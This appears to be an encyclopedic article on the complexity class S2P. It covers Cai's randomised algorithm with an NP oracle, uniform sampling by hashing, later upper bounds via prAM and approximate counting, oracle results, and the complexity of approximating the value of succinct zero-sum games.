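The algorithm would also give correct answers without random draws, but it could take far too long. It would repeatedly add any unbeaten column to a collection and look for a row that beats the whole collection. Suppose there are 2^20 rows and 2^20 columns, and row k beats columns 1 to k and loses to the rest, so the last row is irrefutable. If every search returns the first suitable string, the procedure finds column 1 and row 1, then column 2 and row 2, and so on for 2^20 rounds.

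With 30 random columns a round, the same matrix takes about five rounds. The first row that beats every column in the sample has the same number as the highest column drawn. On average, the highest of 30 random draws lies about 30/31 of the way along the unbeaten columns, so each round leaves only about 1/31 of them unbeaten.

Cai's analysis shows that random draws make similar progress on every matrix, although the guaranteed progress is only a halving. Call a row *bad* in a given round if it beats fewer than half of the unbeaten columns. A bad row beats one random unbeaten column with probability below 1/2, and it beats all s of them with probability below 2^-s. There are at most 2^n bad rows, so by the union bound the probability that any bad row beats the whole sample is below

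2^n · 2^-s = 2^(n−s).

If no bad row beats the sample, then the row the oracle finds in step 4 beats at least half of the unbeaten columns. There are 2^n unbeaten columns at the start, so at most 2^(n−k) remain after k such rounds. After n + 1 rounds this bound is below 1, so none remain.

On a no-instance, the number of unbeaten columns can't reach zero, because the all-0 column is always unbeaten. So the algorithm must have answered no in some earlier round, unless it added a bad row to the list.

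With 20-bit certificates, the matrix has about a trillion entries. If s = 30, a bad row gets through in a given round with probability below 2^-10 (1 in 1,024). The algorithm runs for at most 21 rounds, so it reports failure with probability below 21/1,024, or about 2%, ignoring sampler failures. Each extra sample per round halves this bound, and 40 samples per round reduce it to about 1 in 50,000. One can also rerun the algorithm whenever it reports failure.

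The number of samples per round grows only in proportion to n. For 1,000-bit certificates, the matrix has 2^2000 entries, but with 1,020 samples a round and at most 1,001 rounds, the algorithm fails with probability below one in a thousand. Each round needs slightly more than n samples because they must rule out up to 2^n bad rows at once. Ten samples would rule out a single bad row 99.9% of the time.

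The halving argument works for every matrix of 0s and 1s. The promise that the matrix has a full row or column is needed only to interpret the result. In matching pennies, no row beats a sample that contains both heads and tails, so the algorithm answers no. If every draw is heads, the algorithm adds the heads row, then the tails row, and answers yes. Either answer is acceptable because matching pennies breaks the promise. In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that Cai's proof covers promise-S2P as well as S2P. They also give a different proof, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts weights on one player's certificates.

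### Drawing a uniform sample with an NP oracle

The algorithm can quickly test whether a column is unbeaten by playing it against each row on the list. It could draw random strings until one passes, but this takes too long once unbeaten columns are rare. With 100-bit certificates, fewer than one string in 10^15 passes after 50 successful rounds. The algorithm can always use the oracle to find an unbeaten column bit by bit, but this search returns the same column every time. In the matrix where row k beats columns 1 to k, it would return the first unbeaten column, and the procedure would again take a million rounds.

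An algorithm that can count the strings in a set that begin with any given prefix can also sample uniformly from the set, by choosing one bit at a time. Suppose the set contains 010, 011 and 101. Two of the three strings begin with 0, so we choose 0 as the first bit with probability 2/3. If the first bit is 0, the second must be 1, and the last is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The string 010 therefore comes out with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as do the others.

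In 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that approximate counts are enough for sampling. According to *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998), the 1986 method draws exactly uniform samples with a Sigma2P oracle and almost uniform ones with an NP oracle. A Sigma2P oracle would not help here, since one query to it already decides the game. Bellare and colleagues obtained exactly uniform samples with an NP oracle.

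Their method uses *hashing*. A hash function assigns every n-bit string a shorter label, and the strings with the same label form a cell. The procedure picks a random cell, uses the oracle to list the unbeaten columns in it, and picks one of those. In detail:

1. If there are at most 2n² unbeaten columns, list them all with the oracle, return one at random, and stop.
2. Otherwise choose a random hash function with one cell, then two, then four, and so on. Each time, ask the oracle whether any cell contains 2n² or more unbeaten columns. Stop at the first hash function for which none does.
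3. Pick a cell at random and list its unbeaten columns. Let c be their number.
4. Pick a random number j from 1 to 2n². If j is at most c, return the j-th column on the list. Otherwise report failure.

The question in step 2 is in NP, because a label and 2n² different unbeaten columns that share it are a short proof that the cell is too full. If the number of cells reaches its upper limit, the procedure instead labels each string with its first bits, which makes every cell small enough.

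Step 4 makes the result exactly uniform by giving every cell the same set of numbered slots and picking one slot at random. Suppose there are two cells, with four unbeaten columns in one and one in the other. With four slots per cell, each of the five columns comes out with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and with probability 3/8 the procedure hits an empty slot and reports failure. If it instead chose a cell and then one of the columns in it, the lone column would come out with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/8. In general, with m cells and 2n² slots per cell, every unbeaten column has probability 1/(2n²m), however unevenly the hash function spreads the columns.

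The balance of the cells affects only how often the procedure fails. Bellare and colleagues use a random polynomial over a finite field as the hash function, which gives any n different strings independent random labels. They prove that, for large enough n, the procedure succeeds with probability at least 1/5.

For 32-bit certificates and 2^30 unbeaten columns, a hash function with 2^20 cells puts 1,024 unbeaten columns in a cell on average. Their bound implies that the probability that any cell has fewer than 512 or more than 1,536 of them is below one in ten million. With 2,048 slots per cell, the procedure succeeds about half the time.

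This procedure's failures add to the 2% computed for 20-bit certificates. The main algorithm draws at most 21 × 30 = 630 samples. If each attempt fails with probability at most 0.8, fifty attempts all fail with probability at most about 1.4 × 10^-5. Allowing fifty attempts per sample therefore adds less than one percentage point to the total.

### Cai's own sampler

Cai noted that earlier sampling methods would work but gave a simpler one with a weaker guarantee, which does not require uniform sampling. The method has to return polynomially many unbeaten columns, and for any set containing more than half of the unbeaten columns, the probability that the sample misses the set must be at most 2^-2n.

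The columns that beat a bad row make up more than half of the unbeaten ones, so the sample misses all of them, and the bad row can beat the whole sample, with probability at most 2^-2n. There are at most 2^n bad rows, so by the union bound the probability that any of them beats the whole sample is at most 2^n · 2^-2n = 2^-n. For 32-bit certificates, this bound is about one in four billion per round.

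The sampler first estimates the number of unbeaten columns. It chooses 4n random hash functions with k-bit labels. A function *isolates* an unbeaten column if no other unbeaten column has the same label. The sampler then asks the oracle whether each unbeaten column has at least one function that isolates it. A counterexample is short, since it consists of one unbeaten column and, for each function, another unbeaten column with the same label.

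Each function can isolate at most 2^k columns, since the columns it isolates all have different labels. If the oracle confirms that the 4n functions together isolate every unbeaten column, there are at most 4n · 2^k such columns. By a lemma of Michael Sipser, random functions very probably isolate all of them once 2^(k−1) is at least their number. The smallest k that passes the test gives an estimate of their number that is correct to within a factor of 16n. For 32-bit certificates that factor is 512, but the next step works even with an estimate this crude.

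The sampler now chooses a new hash function with many more labels than there are unbeaten columns, so that on average few columns share a label. It picks random labels until the oracle reports an unbeaten column with the chosen label, then finds that column bit by bit. Columns that share a label are less likely to be drawn, so the draw is not uniform. But if at least three quarters of the unbeaten columns have unique labels, any set containing more than half of the unbeaten columns includes at least a quarter of all unbeaten columns with unique labels. A draw is then in that set with probability at least 1/4. The sampler uses n hash functions, in case some produce too many shared labels, and repeats the procedure 5n times. The chance of missing the set in every repetition is at most (3/4)^(5n) plus a small term for failed draws.

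Cai's algorithm uses this sampler only when more than n² unbeaten columns remain. Otherwise, it lists them all and asks the oracle, for each one, whether any row beats it. If some column loses to no row, it is irrefutable and the answer is no. If every listed column loses to some row, the answer is yes, because an all-0 column would have been on the list. In this case, the rows collected so far may not beat every column, but they do once the algorithm adds, for each listed column, a row that beats it.

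### What the theorem improved

Before 2001 the best known upper bound on S2P was Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P, which follows directly from the definition. Goldreich and Zuckerman's 1997 survey of the classes between P and the second level of the hierarchy used the letter X for both S2P and ZPP^NP in a diagram. The two classes had the same known inclusions above and below, and nobody knew how they compared. The blog Computational Complexity (2002) called Cai's theorem a big breakthrough and linked its proof to a circuit-learning algorithm by Nader Bshouty and others.

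The older bound guarantees that short evidence exists for either answer, but it gives no method for finding that evidence. Given an irrefutable certificate, a polynomial-time machine could confirm it with one query, asking an NP oracle whether any opposing certificate beats it. Cai's theorem provides a method for finding a different kind of evidence, a set of certificates such that every opposing certificate loses to at least one of them. The oracle can confirm such a set also with one query.

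The theorem also gives a shorter proof that MA lies in ZPP^NP. Goldreich and Zuckerman, and independently Vikraman Arvind and Johannes Köbler, proved this in the late 1990s. Russell and Sundaram had already shown that MA lies in S2P, so the result follows by combining the two inclusions.

### What it leaves open

The algorithm usually does not produce an irrefutable certificate. A yes-answer comes with up to n + 1 rows, and in the first run above the list contained a, b and c but not d. The algorithm can test whether a given row is irrefutable, but finding such a row bit by bit would require deciding whether any irrefutable row begins with 0, which is again a Sigma2P question. Chakaravarthy and Roy proved that a ZPP^NP algorithm that always found an irrefutable certificate would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to BPP^NP.

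The other gap is the algorithm's randomness, which it uses only to find a row that beats at least half of the unbeaten columns. A deterministic algorithm could try to build that row bit by bit, checking at each step whether some row with a given prefix beats at least half. Chakaravarthy and Roy note that this check involves counting an exponentially large set and is not an NP question. They found a deterministic algorithm that tolerates small errors in the counts, but it needs a different oracle. It is not known whether an NP oracle is enough without randomness.

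### The proof relativises

Cai's proof relativises, meaning that it still works when every machine involved receives the same extra subroutine A. The algorithm uses the verifier only to find out who wins on given certificates. If the verifier may call A, the questions in steps 1 and 3 are whether some string passes a polynomial-time test with access to A, and an NP^A oracle can answer them. The hashing steps need only a quick test for whether a column is unbeaten, and the union bound is a statement about matrices, which does not depend on A. Therefore S2P lies in ZPP^NP relative to every A.

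Buhrman and Fortnow's oracle separation extends from ZPP^NP to S2P only because Cai's theorem still holds relative to their oracle.

Relativisation also restricts how anyone could remove the coin tosses. A deterministic version of Cai's algorithm that used only an NP oracle and treated the verifier as a black box would put S2P in P^NP relative to every oracle. But S2P lies outside P^NP relative to Gilboa and colleagues' oracle and an older one by Christopher Wilson. According to *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious*, a paper on circuit lower bounds, every P^NP language has linear-size circuits in Wilson's relativised world, whereas S2P contains languages that need larger circuits relative to any oracle.

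## Tighter upper bounds and the question of P^NP

Cai's algorithm tosses coins only to find a row that beats at least half of the unbeaten columns. A deterministic algorithm can find a good enough row if it may call a subroutine that estimates the sizes of very large sets, although such estimates normally rely on randomised protocols. Results from 2008 and 2026 have narrowed down what this subroutine must do. It is open whether an NP oracle could replace it, which would make S2P equal to P^NP.

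### Every matrix has a small collectively irrefutable set

In 1999 Oded Goldreich and Avi Wigderson observed that every matrix of 0s and 1s, even one without a full line, has a small set of rows or columns that is collectively irrefutable. If the matrix has 2^n rows and 2^m columns, then either some m + 1 rows together beat every column, or some n columns together beat every row.

The proof adds rows one at a time, always choosing a row that beats at least half of the columns still unbeaten. If such a row always exists, at most 2^(m−k) columns remain unbeaten after k rows, and none remain after m + 1. Otherwise, at some point every row beats fewer than half of the set Q of unbeaten columns, and so loses to more than half of Q. So for any set of rows, some column in Q beats more than half of them. Choosing such a column, discarding the rows it beats, and repeating with the rest leaves fewer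 than 2^(n−k) rows after k columns, and none after n.

Chakaravarthy and Roy state the lemma with m rows or n columns. In matching pennies, n = m = 1 and neither player has a single winning choice, so one of the two bounds needs the extra 1. For either player, the set of heads and tails contains a winning reply to each of the opponent's choices, so a matrix can have collectively irrefutable sets on both sides. In an S2P game only one side can have such a set, so finding one decides the game.

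### Building a good row with an Arthur–Merlin oracle

Chakaravarthy and Roy proved in 2008 that S2P ⊆ P^prAM, the class of problems solvable in deterministic polynomial time with an oracle for a promise problem in prAM. A promise problem is in prAM if it has an AM protocol, in which the randomised verifier, Arthur, shows his random string to the prover, Merlin, before Merlin replies. On a yes-instance Merlin has a reply that Arthur accepts for every random string, and on a no-instance he has one for at most half of them.

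Suppose that the matrix has an all-1 row. Like Cai's algorithm, this one adds rows to a list until every column is beaten, but it builds each new row bit by bit, without sampling. Let the score of a prefix be the largest fraction of the unbeaten columns that any single row with that prefix beats. The empty prefix has score 1, because the all-1 row extends it. If a prefix has score ρ, its best row continues with either 0 or 1, so at least one of the two longer prefixes also has score ρ. The oracle can distinguish a score of at least ρ from a score of at most ρ − ε, but as far as anyone knows it cannot compare scores exactly. Each bit therefore lowers the score by at most ε. With n-bit rows and ε = 1/n², the finished row beats at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the unbeaten columns. For 20-bit certificates, ε is 1/400 and the row beats at least 95% of them.

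A gap of 1/400 is too narrow for a direct test, so the algorithm widens it by looking at lists of r = 16m/ε² unbeaten columns. A row passes a list if it beats at least a fraction ρ − ε/2 of the columns on it. A row with score ρ passes at least half of all lists, and a row with score ρ − ε passes almost none. Merlin names a row and must convince Arthur that it passes many lists. Arthur draws random hash functions, and Merlin must produce a list the row passes that, under each function, has the same hash value as some other list the row passes. Such a list always exists if the row passes enough lists, and exists at most half the time if it passes few, by the lemma of Sipser that Cai also used. For 20-bit certificates r is 51.2 million, so the bound is polynomial but far from practical.

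It is not known in advance whether the matrix's full line is a row or a column, so the algorithm runs once looking for rows and once, with the roles swapped, looking for columns. One of the runs must produce a collectively irrefutable set, and one NP query per output determines which run did.

Chakaravarthy and Roy also made the Goldreich–Wigderson lemma constructive for arbitrary matrices. They form a larger matrix whose rows are lists of m original rows, where a list has a 1 in a column if any of its rows does. By the lemma, either this matrix has an all-1 row, or the corresponding matrix whose columns are lists of n original columns has an all-0 column. (Because of the lemma's extra 1, one of the lists must be one longer.) Their algorithm finds at most m lists in the first case, or m² rows in total, and at most n² columns in the second. For 20-bit certificates, both bounds are 400.

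The new bound does not replace Cai's, because nobody knows how P^prAM compares with ZPP^NP. Chakaravarthy and Roy showed only that P^prAM lies in BPP^NP, where a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle may err. Their result still yields Cai's theorem. A randomised algorithm can answer each prAM question by tossing Arthur's coins and asking an NP oracle whether Merlin has a passing reply. Some answers may be wrong, so the algorithm checks the final set with the NP oracle and reports failure if the set does not win.

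### Approximate counting is enough

The prAM question above, whether some row beats many columns, combines a search with a count. A simpler subroutine only counts. Given a circuit and a number N, it must distinguish circuits with at least N satisfying inputs from circuits with at most N/2. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026) explains that this problem is complete for prSBP, the promise version of SBP, a class that lies between MA and AM. The corresponding complete problem for prAM counts the inputs that a *nondeterministic* circuit accepts, meaning those for which some additional guessed string makes the circuit output 1.

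Asking about N = 1, 2, 4 and so on until the answer becomes no gives the number of satisfying inputs to within a factor of 4. Counting k-tuples of satisfying inputs gives a better estimate. A circuit with s satisfying inputs has s^k such tuples, so knowing s^k to within a factor of 4 gives s to within a factor of 4^(1/k), which is less than 1.03 when k = 50.

In *Upper and Lower Bounds*, which first circulated in 2025, Hirsch and Volkovich used approximate counting to find the minimum of a linear order. That handles the games in which the verifier keeps the smaller of two candidates. In November 2026, in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, Hirsch and Volkovich extended the method to every S2P game and proved

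P^prS2P ⊆ P^prSBP.

The procedure keeps a list R of rows and a list T of columns, both empty at first. A row is *live* if no column in T beats it, and a column is live if no row in R beats it. Each round has three steps.

1. If no column is live, stop and output R. If no row is live, stop and output T.
2. Consider all pairs of a live row and a live column. Estimate the number of 1s and the number of 0s among them, each to within a factor of 2.
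3. If the estimate for 1s is at least as large, find a live row that beats more than a quarter of the live columns and add it to R. Otherwise find a live column that beats more than a quarter of the live rows and add it to T.

The symbol that the procedure chooses fills at least a third of the pairs, because the other symbol can be at most twice as common. If the chosen symbol is 1, the live rows therefore beat at least a third of the live columns on average. The procedure then builds a row bit by bit. At each step it estimates this average separately for the live rows that continue with 0 and those that continue with 1, and keeps the bit with the larger estimate. The subroutine can supply these estimates because each average is a ratio of two counts. If certificates have at most d bits, estimates with relative error 1/(8d) lower the average by a factor of at most e^(1/4) ≈ 1.28 over the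 whole search. This factor is less than 4/3, so the finished row beats more than a quarter of the live columns.

Here is a run with exact counts on a matrix whose eighth column is all 0s, so that the correct answer is no:

| yes-prover ↓ / no-prover → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
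| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix has 17 ones and 15 zeros, so the procedure looks for a row. Rows a and b beat 4.5 columns on average and rows c and d beat 4, so it keeps a and b, then picks a, which beats five. Columns 6, 7 and 8 are still live and contain five ones and seven zeros, so the procedure now looks for a column. Column 6 beats two rows and columns 7 and 8 beat 2.5 on average, so it keeps 7 and 8, then picks 8, which beats all four rows. No row is still live, so the procedure outputs T = {8} and the answer is no. Choosing row a was unnecessary but didn't make the answer wrong.

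Choosing for the other side can even help. Suppose that one row out of a million is all 1s and the others are all 0s. Zeros are denser, so the procedure first picks a column, which beats every row except the all-1s row. In the next round, the procedure adds that row to R because it is the only live one.

Each round removes more than a quarter of one of the two live sets, so it leaves less than 3/4 of the product of their sizes. If the yes-prover's certificates have a bits and the no-prover's have b, the product starts at 2^(a+b), and the procedure stops once it falls below 1. Three rounds leave less than 27/64 of the product, which is under half. Hirsch and Volkovich bound the number of certificates by 3(a + b) + 1. For a = b = 20 this is 121, and applying the factor 3/4 directly gives at most 97 rounds. The lemma guarantees a set of at most 21 certificates, so using only approximate counts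 gives a larger bound, but one that grows linearly with certificate length, unlike m² and n².

No column beats an all-1 row, so such a row always stays live and the procedure never outputs T on a matrix that has one. Similarly, it never outputs R on a matrix with an all-0 column. If the matrix has neither, the procedure still stops and outputs one of the lists, so the theorem covers P^prS2P as well as S2P. Nobody has shown that P^prS2P lies in S2P.

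The result appears in a recent preprint by Hirsch and Volkovich, who disclose that they used the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at most stages of preparing it and state that they verified all of the content. The proof of this bound takes about a page, and the steps above contain all its main ideas.

Every prSBP problem is also in prAM, so P^prSBP lies inside P^prAM and the 2026 bound is at least as good as the 2008 bound. Nobody knows whether P^prSBP contains ZPP^NP, so these two upper bounds on S2P may be incomparable.

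### The case for equality with P^NP

S2P contains P^NP, so the two are equal if a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can decide every S2P game. The theory of pseudorandomness gives good conditional evidence that such an algorithm exists, by turning a problem that is hard for circuits into a short list of strings that can stand in for random ones.

Ronen Shaltiel and Christopher Umans proved in 2006 that S2P = P^NP under a hardness assumption. Let E^NP be the class of problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)) with an NP oracle. An *SV-nondeterministic* circuit may read a guessed string along with its input, provided that every successful guess gives the same answer. The assumption, as Chakaravarthy and Roy state it, is that for some ε > 0, a problem in E^NP requires such circuits to have size at least 2^(εn) at all large input lengths. So the problem stays exponentially hard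 even with guessing and a separate circuit for each input length. Many theorists find assumptions of this type plausible, but nobody can prove them.

Shaltiel and Umans started from Cai's algorithm, whose only random step is sampling. Chakaravarthy and Roy obtained the same conclusion from P^prAM, using a construction by Peter Bro Miltersen and N. V. Vinodchandran. Under the assumption, a P^NP algorithm can compute a polynomial-length list of strings that includes at least one member of every large set of a certain kind. On a no-instance, the random strings to which Merlin has no passing reply form such a set. The algorithm can therefore replace Arthur's coin tosses with one NP question, namely whether Merlin has a passing reply to every string on the list. He does on a yes-instance, but on a no-instance the list includes at least one string to which he has none.

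The 2026 theorem needs only a weaker condition, that some P^NP algorithm solves the approximate counting problem by any method. Such an algorithm can replace the oracle in the procedure above, which gives P^prS2P = P^NP and therefore S2P = P^NP. The older hardness assumption implies this condition because it puts all of P^prAM in P^NP.

### What a proof would have to deliver

A proof of S2P = P^NP without assumptions would also settle the hard circuit question of whether P/poly contains EXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(poly(n)) with an NP oracle. Fortnow and colleagues showed that a P^NP algorithm for approximating the value of succinct zero-sum games would imply that it does not. Every S2P game is a zero-sum game of this kind, with value 1 or 0, so such an algorithm would also put S2P, and with it MA, in P^NP.

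The implication needs only MA ⊆ P^NP. Assume this, and suppose for contradiction that every problem in EXP^NP has polynomial-size circuits.

1. *EXP^NP would equal EXP*, exponential time without the oracle. Take a machine that makes exponentially many NP queries on input x. A circuit of polynomial size could then compute any bit of the true list of answers, together with a satisfying assignment for each "yes". An exponential-time algorithm can try every circuit of that size, write out the list that each one describes, and check its assignments. It compares the surviving lists by the rule of the replay protocol, in which the "yes" wins at the first disagreement. The true list is among them and loses to none, so the algorithm finds the right output.
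2. *EXP would equal MA.* László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that this follows if EXP has polynomial-size circuits. Every problem in EXP has a proof system in which a randomised verifier questions provers who themselves need only exponential time. Merlin can send small circuits that compute the provers' replies, and Arthur can question the circuits.
3. *MA lies in P^NP* by assumption, so EXP^NP would lie in P^NP.

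This contradicts the time hierarchy theorem. An exponential-time machine with an NP oracle can simulate each polynomial-time machine that has the same oracle and give the opposite answer on some input. So EXP^NP must contain a problem without polynomial-size circuits.

Nobody has proved this lower bound, and the difficulty of proving such bounds explains much of why the equality is still open, but it isn't evidence that the equality is false. The hardness assumption that implies S2P = P^NP is a much stronger lower bound of a similar kind, so anyone who believes it also expects this one to hold. Proving the equality through approximate counting would require an even stronger lower bound. According to Hirsch and Volkovich, Barış Aydınlıoğlu and colleagues showed that a P^NP algorithm for approximate counting would give a problem in E^NP that needs circuits of size 2^n/n, close to the maximum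 for any problem.

### What oracles rule out

The oracles of Wilson and of Gilboa and colleagues separate S2P from P^NP. But relative to an oracle for a PSPACE-complete problem, P equals NP and the polynomial hierarchy collapses to P, so S2P equals P^NP. Any proof that settles whether the two classes are equal must therefore use a fact that fails for some oracle.

The separating oracles also limit the approach through approximate counting. The procedure of Hirsch and Volkovich uses the verifier only to look up entries, so it works relative to any oracle. If a P^NP algorithm could count approximately relative to one of the separating oracles, S2P would equal P^NP relative to that oracle, which is a contradiction. Therefore, no proof that a P^NP algorithm can count approximately can relativise.

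None of this shows which answer is correct, because true theorems can fail relative to some oracles. The theorem about EXP and MA in step 2, for example, has a proof that does not relativise, as Hirsch and Volkovich note.

Oracles separate S2P from AM in both directions. In 1988, Fortnow and Sipser built an oracle relative to which coNP is not contained in AM. S2P contains coNP relative to every oracle, so S2P is not contained in AM relative to their oracle. In 1989, Miklos Santha built an oracle relative to which AM is not contained in Sigma2P, and therefore not in S2P. Another oracle, by Elmar Böhler, Christian Glaßer and Daniel Meister, separates SBP from AM. This suggests approximate counting is weaker than an AM oracle, although it does not by itself separate P^prSBP from P^prAM.

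PP is the class of problems for which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm is right with probability above 1/2, however small the margin. Richard Beigel built an oracle relative to which P^NP, and therefore S2P, is not contained in PP. The 2026 procedure chooses each counting question in light of earlier answers, and Hirsch and Volkovich ask whether it could submit them all at once. If it could, S2P would lie in PP, and so would P^NP, so by Beigel's result any proof that it can must be non-relativising. Conversely, if S2P contained PP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to S2P. S2P is closed under Turing reductions, so it would also contain P^PP, which contains the whole hierarchy by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda.

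## Approximating the value of succinct zero-sum games

In many games, such as matching pennies, neither player has a certificate that always wins. If the players choose their certificates at random instead, each can guarantee some probability of winning. When a circuit computes the game's matrix, estimating that probability is exactly as hard as deciding promise-S2P games.

### Mixed strategies and the value of a game

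A *pure strategy* is a single certificate, and a *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's certificates. If the yes-prover draws a row from a mixed strategy P and the no-prover independently draws a column from a mixed strategy Q, the yes-prover wins with probability M(P, Q), the expected payoff. The game is *zero-sum* because one player's gain is the other's loss.

In matching pennies, a yes-prover that tosses a fair coin wins with probability 1/2 against either column, and a no-prover that tosses a fair coin loses with probability 1/2 against either row. Neither can do better. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' guarantees meet in this way in every finite zero-sum game:

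max_P min_Q M(P, Q) = min_Q max_P M(P, Q) = v.

This is the minmax theorem, and v is the *value* of the game. On the left side the yes-prover announces its distribution first, and on the right side the no-prover does. Since the two sides are equal, a player does no worse by announcing its distribution first, as long as it keeps the outcome of its draw secret.

The value can be any fraction between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the numbers 1 to 5 are arranged in a circle. The yes-prover picks three neighbouring numbers, the no-prover picks one number, and the yes-prover wins if its three include the no-prover's number. If the yes-prover chooses uniformly at random, it wins with probability 3/5 whatever the no-prover picks. If the no-prover chooses uniformly at random, the yes-prover wins with probability 3/5 whatever three it picks, so the value is 3/5. *DVALUE for Boolean games is EXP-complete*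 (Ianovski, 2014) uses games of this kind to imitate fractional payoffs with a formula whose only outcomes are a win or a loss.

A matrix with an all-1 row has value 1. Conversely, if the value is 1, some mixed strategy beats every column with certainty, so every row it plays with positive probability is all 1s. Likewise, the value is 0 exactly when there is an all-0 column. The games that decide S2P problems are therefore those whose value is always 1 or 0.

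### The approximation problem

A *succinct* zero-sum game is specified by a Boolean circuit that computes the entries of the payoff matrix and may be far smaller than the matrix. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, call games represented this way circuit games and note that they include essentially every game with efficiently computable payoffs.

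Fortnow and colleagues define a promise problem called Succinct zero-sum Game Value, or SGV. The input is a circuit C, a threshold u and a whole number k.

- On a yes-instance, the value of the game is at least u + 1/k.
- On a no-instance, the value is at most u − 1/k.

The input gives k in unary, as a string of k ones, so a polynomial-time algorithm may take time polynomial in k. It can reach a precision of 1/1,000 in a moderate amount of time, but not a precision of 2^-100.

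A subroutine for SGV is enough to estimate the value. We run it on the thresholds 0, 1/k, 2/k, ... until it outputs no. Its output may be arbitrary when the value is within 1/k of the threshold but must be correct otherwise, so the first threshold with output no is less than 2/k from the value.

### Short lists in place of mixed strategies

An optimal mixed strategy over 2^100 certificates may need 2^100 probabilities, which is too many for any prover to write down. In 1994, Ingo Althöfer and, independently, Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* showed that a player can do almost as well by choosing uniformly from a short list.

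Suppose the opponent has c certificates and we accept an error of ε > 0. If k > ln(c) / (2ε²), there is a list of k certificates, possibly with repeats, such that choosing uniformly at random from it guarantees an expected payoff within ε of the game's value.

The proof for the yes-prover uses k rows drawn independently from an optimal mixed strategy. Each drawn row beats any fixed column with probability at least v. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent samples strays from its mean. It implies that the probability that at most a v − ε fraction of the k rows beat this column is at most e^(−2kε²). The probability that this happens for any of the c columns is at most c · e^(−2kε²), which is below 1 for the stated k. So there is a list of k rows in which, for every column, more than a v − ε fraction of the rows beat it.

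With 2^100 certificates on each side, ln(c) is about 69.3, so 3,466 certificates are enough for an error of 0.1. The list takes 346,600 bits. Using 200-bit certificates would double the number needed, and reducing the error to 0.05 would quadruple it.

A player can use a far shorter list if it only has to contain at least one winning certificate against each opposing certificate. By the lemma of Goldreich and Wigderson, 101 certificates are enough for at least one of the players to do this. Lipton and Young prove a general version for any value above 0. The list of 3,466 certificates also preserves how often the player wins.

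### Why the problem is complete for promise-S2P

Fortnow and colleagues proved in 2005 that SGV is complete for promise-S2P. They believed it was the first natural problem shown to be complete for the class.

Hardness follows from the definitions. Given a promise-S2P problem with verifier V and an input x, the reduction outputs the circuit that computes V(x, y, z) from y and z, with u = 1/2 and k = 3. The game this circuit defines has value 1 if x is a yes-instance and 0 if x is a no-instance, so the output is a yes-instance of SGV in the first case and a no-instance in the second.

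To prove membership, we need a one-round game in which the prover whose claim is true has an irrefutable certificate. Each prover submits a list of s certificates, where s is large enough for the theorem on short lists to give error 1/(2k). The verifier plays every certificate on one list against every certificate on the other. The yes-prover wins the game if its certificates win more than a fraction u of these plays.

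Suppose the value is at least u + 1/k. Then the yes-prover has a list that beats every single column at least a fraction

u + 1/k − 1/(2k) = u + 1/(2k)

of the time. This holds for each column on the no-prover's list, so it also holds for their average, and the yes-prover wins whatever list the no-prover sends. If the value is at most u − 1/k, the no-prover has an irrefutable list for the same reason.

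For u = 1/2 and k = 5, the verifier must distinguish games of value at least 0.7 from games of value at most 0.3. If certificates are 100 bits long, each prover sends 3,466 of them, and the verifier evaluates the circuit about 12 million times.

If the value is close to u, there may be no irrefutable list for either prover. In matching pennies with u = 1/2, the yes-prover can win more than half of the plays against a list of only heads. If the no-prover instead sends one heads and one tails, the yes-prover always gets exactly half, which counts as a loss. That list is therefore irrefutable, but a small change in the rules for ties would make it refutable. Inputs with values this close to u lie outside SGV's promise.

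### Verifiers that toss coins

Russell and Sundaram used lists of shifts to show that S2P does not grow if the verifier may toss coins. The completeness of SGV gives another proof, which also covers provers who use mixed strategies. In this setting, the prover arguing for the correct answer only has to win with probability at least 2/3, whatever the other prover does.

Let r be the verifier's random string. In the modified game, the yes-prover sends its certificate y and a string a, and the no-prover sends z and a string b. Both a and b are as long as r. The verifier tosses no coins and uses a ⊕ b as its random string.

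This change does not affect the value, because each player can keep its old guarantee. The yes-prover can draw y from its optimal strategy in the original game and choose a uniformly at random. Then a ⊕ b is uniformly random for every b, so the yes-prover wins at least as often as before. The no-prover can do the same with z and b.

In the simplest case, the verifier ignores both certificates and declares the yes-prover the winner if a coin lands heads. To replace the coin, each prover sends one bit, and the XOR of the two bits decides the winner. The new game is matching pennies, and its value is 1/2, the same as the original game's.

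The modified game has a deterministic verifier and a value of at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, so it is an instance of SGV with u = 1/2 and k = 6. The provers can therefore send short lists, which puts the problem in S2P. Any gap of at least one over a polynomial would also suffice.

Fortnow and colleagues applied the idea to MA. The yes-prover sends its message and a random string, the no-prover sends only a random string, and the MA verifier runs on the XOR of the two strings. The value is at least 2/3 on yes-instances and at most 1/3 on no-instances, which gives another proof that MA lies in S2P. Without the message, the same argument shows that BPP lies in S2P. For an algorithm that uses 100 random bits and errs with probability 1/3, the formula above with ε = 1/6 gives 1,248 strings per prover, and the verifier takes a majority vote over about 1.56 million runs. Unlike the protocol with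 lists of shifts, this one works without first reducing the algorithm's error.

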